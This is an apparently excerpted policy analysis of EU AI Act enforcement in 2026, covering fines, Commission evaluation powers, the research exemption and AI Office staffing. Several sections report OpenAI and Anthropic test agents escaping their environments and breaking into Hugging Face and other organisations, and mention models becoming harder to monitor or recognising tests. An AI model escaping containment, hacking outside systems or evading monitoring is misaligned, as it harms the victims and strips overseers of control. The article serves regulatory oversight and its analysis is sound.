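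The two limits on fines are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15% of it, while the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for companies that refuse information or access. This appears to be a mistake, because Article 101 sets the higher maximum for these offences too. The lower figures come from Article 99, where they apply to misleading answers to national authorities and notified bodies.

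Of the European Commission's powers, the power to evaluate models goes furthest beyond what outsiders could previously do. Under its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, the Commission can demand access to a model's source code and weights, the computers that host it, and its internal state while it runs. Evaluators can receive any level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, which is useful because a company that saw the test questions could train its next model to answer them.

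The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. It must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with an AI provider, and whether they have had a contract with one in at least the previous twelve months. The company being evaluated can object to an expert if it gives reasons, but it does not choose or pay the expert, whereas it does both for an ISO/IEC 42001 audit.

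If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, the Commission can also block a model on the basis of a preliminary finding, before it opens formal proceedings. At an earlier stage, a company can offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. OpenAI, for example, has said that it now monitors more of its internal training and testing. If the Commission accepted this as a binding commitment, OpenAI could no longer quietly cut back the monitoring to save computing power.

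### The first test

Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic gave the Commission its first difficult case before its enforcement powers began. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face. On 31 July Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three other organisations during testing, as McNeil reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026).

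By 26 August, the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Borak calls this the first regulatory move under the Act and also mentions hacking incidents involving Meta's models.

By 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported a demand that OpenAI and Anthropic in particular provide information. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the first requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. One question was whether companies run their models in environments that the models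 cannot leave.

The Commission later went back to both companies for more. Uuk summarises a November report in which a Commission spokesperson listed the main points:

- How many incidents happened?
- Where did they affect the EU?
- How have the companies since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices?

The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Its first question was the most basic, yet the Commission still had to ask it four months after the first disclosure. Without a complete count, the AI Office cannot tell whether the two failures were isolated or whether tests of agents regularly cause such failures.

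Citing people familiar with the matter, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which might open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies", according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

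Opening proceedings would start the procedure that can lead to a fine, but it would not mean that either company had broken the law. The Commission would have to set out preliminary findings, give the company at least 21 days to answer them, and let its representatives see the evidence.

Enforcement could take years. Christoph compares the AI Office's position with the Commission's in enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened a case against X within months of the main duties taking effect, but fined nobody in the first year. It first fined X in December 2025, about two years after opening the case. If the AI cases took as long, any fines would come around the end of 2028, when the models involved will probably be obsolete.

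Both companies also disclosed their incidents before 2 August 2026. The duties already applied to them then, but the article on fines did not, so they could object to being fined for earlier conduct. The Commission would have a better case if it could show that a failure continued after that date, for example that a company kept testing agents without adequate monitoring.

The reported investigations target OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed the Code, but not Meta, which did not. Signing therefore does not protect a company from scrutiny, and other companies may conclude that it is safer to disclose less. The duty to report serious incidents is meant to prevent that, but it works only if the AI Office can discover incidents that companies do not report.

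### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

Both incidents happened during testing, and lawyers have argued that the Act's research exemption applies to such testing. In *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Euronews asked whether the Act covers models that escape their test environment.

The argument starts from Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development on a model from the AI Act until the model goes on the market. On this reading, the exemption covers a company that runs an unreleased model in its own laboratory. If the model gets out, the company may have broken laws against hacking or owe the victims compensation, but it has not broken the Act. The exemption is also sensible, because companies need to find out what their models can do before releasing them, and they might test less if they feared a fine for every test that went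 wrong.

According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission would likely reply that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The wording of the Act supports this to some extent. Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. Providers of the most advanced models must also notify the Commission while still developing them. Neither duty would make much sense if the Act covered nothing that happens before release.

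The Commission will also have to establish whether the models were already on the market, since the exemption covers only testing before release. A company that tests a released model with its safeguards removed might claim that it is testing a different version. Another open point is whether the tests count as "testing in real world conditions", which the exemption does not cover. The Act uses this phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so it fits an accidental escape badly, even though the agents reached the real world.

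The Commission probably has a stronger case if it treats the break-ins as evidence rather than as the offence itself. It could argue that a company selling powerful models in the EU had a duty to assess the risk of its agents escaping, and that the escape shows it did this poorly. The company would remain free to test its models but would have to contain the tests. A court might still read Article 2(8) literally, in which case the Act would not apply when a company runs its most capable models with the fewest safeguards, and only the EU's legislators could change that.

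Even if the Commission won, its remedies would be limited, because it cannot withdraw an unreleased model from the European market. It would have to rely on fines and on orders to improve risk assessment, backed by the threat of restricting models that the company does sell in Europe.

### Checking what companies declare

In November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations that work on AI policy, sent EU leaders an open letter about these rules. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell also signed it. According to Uuk's summary, the signatories wanted the Commission to follow up its information requests by using the rest of its powers, up to fines and removal from the market. They also argued that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU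 should be able to verify claims about computing and test results.

Computing is the easier of the two to check. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, reaching the threshold of 10²⁵ operations would take about seven million chip-hours, or 29 days with 10,000 chips. A company that had used 10,000 such chips for two months but declared a total below the threshold would have to explain what else the chips were doing. But the AI Office needs reliable records of chip use to make this comparison, and at present these come mainly from the company itself.

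Test results are harder to check. If a company declares that an agent never left its test environment in 100 runs, the true escape rate could still be as high as 3% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). An inspector would need to know the number of runs, whether the agent had any reason to try to leave, and whether it might have recognised that it was being tested. The best check would be to repeat the test with more runs, which the Commission can now do under Article 92.

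The AI Office has also set up a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers to report violations, and a separate one for companies that build on others' models. Either could reveal an incident that a provider left out of its reports. But an employee in California would have to know about the channel and trust it.

### Staff and technical capacity

In June 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of whom had technical backgrounds. Virkkunen gave these figures in a reply to a member of parliament, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work*. At that size, the unit would have had little more than one person for each of the roughly 30 companies that received information requests in August.

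At the end of July the Commission announced 38 more staff for the AI Office. Even if all of them joined the safety unit, it would have only about 80 people. Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain campaigns for stronger enforcement, so its figure is likely to be somewhat high, but Christoph also considers the office significantly underresourced. The office's workload has also grown, because the Omnibus made it responsible for many AI systems built on their providers' own models.

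The AI Office can draw on outside help. It has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who works on the safety and verification of AI systems, as its lead scientific adviser. According to the European Commission, the office also invited bids for technical assistance before its powers took effect, including help with evaluating the safety and security of agents. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts can formally alert the office to systemic risks. The Commission convened a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss models that had escaped control and the difficulty of monitoring new ones.

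The Commission can appoint panel members directly as evaluators, which would save time, but some may have conflicts of interest. One member, Marius Hobbhahn, co-founded Apollo Research, one of the four organisations now assessing OpenAI's safeguards. The rule on recent contracts could disqualify people with such ties from evaluating OpenAI. Christoph describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as even thinner than the AI Office's own staff, and many of those with the most relevant experience gained it by working with the companies.

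By early December the Commission had confirmed only information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Handling these requests mostly requires people who can read technical documents critically. An evaluation would require people who can run a capable agent, possibly with its safeguards removed, in an environment it cannot leave. Both companies failed to do this in the summer, although they have far more experience with their own models than the AI Office has.
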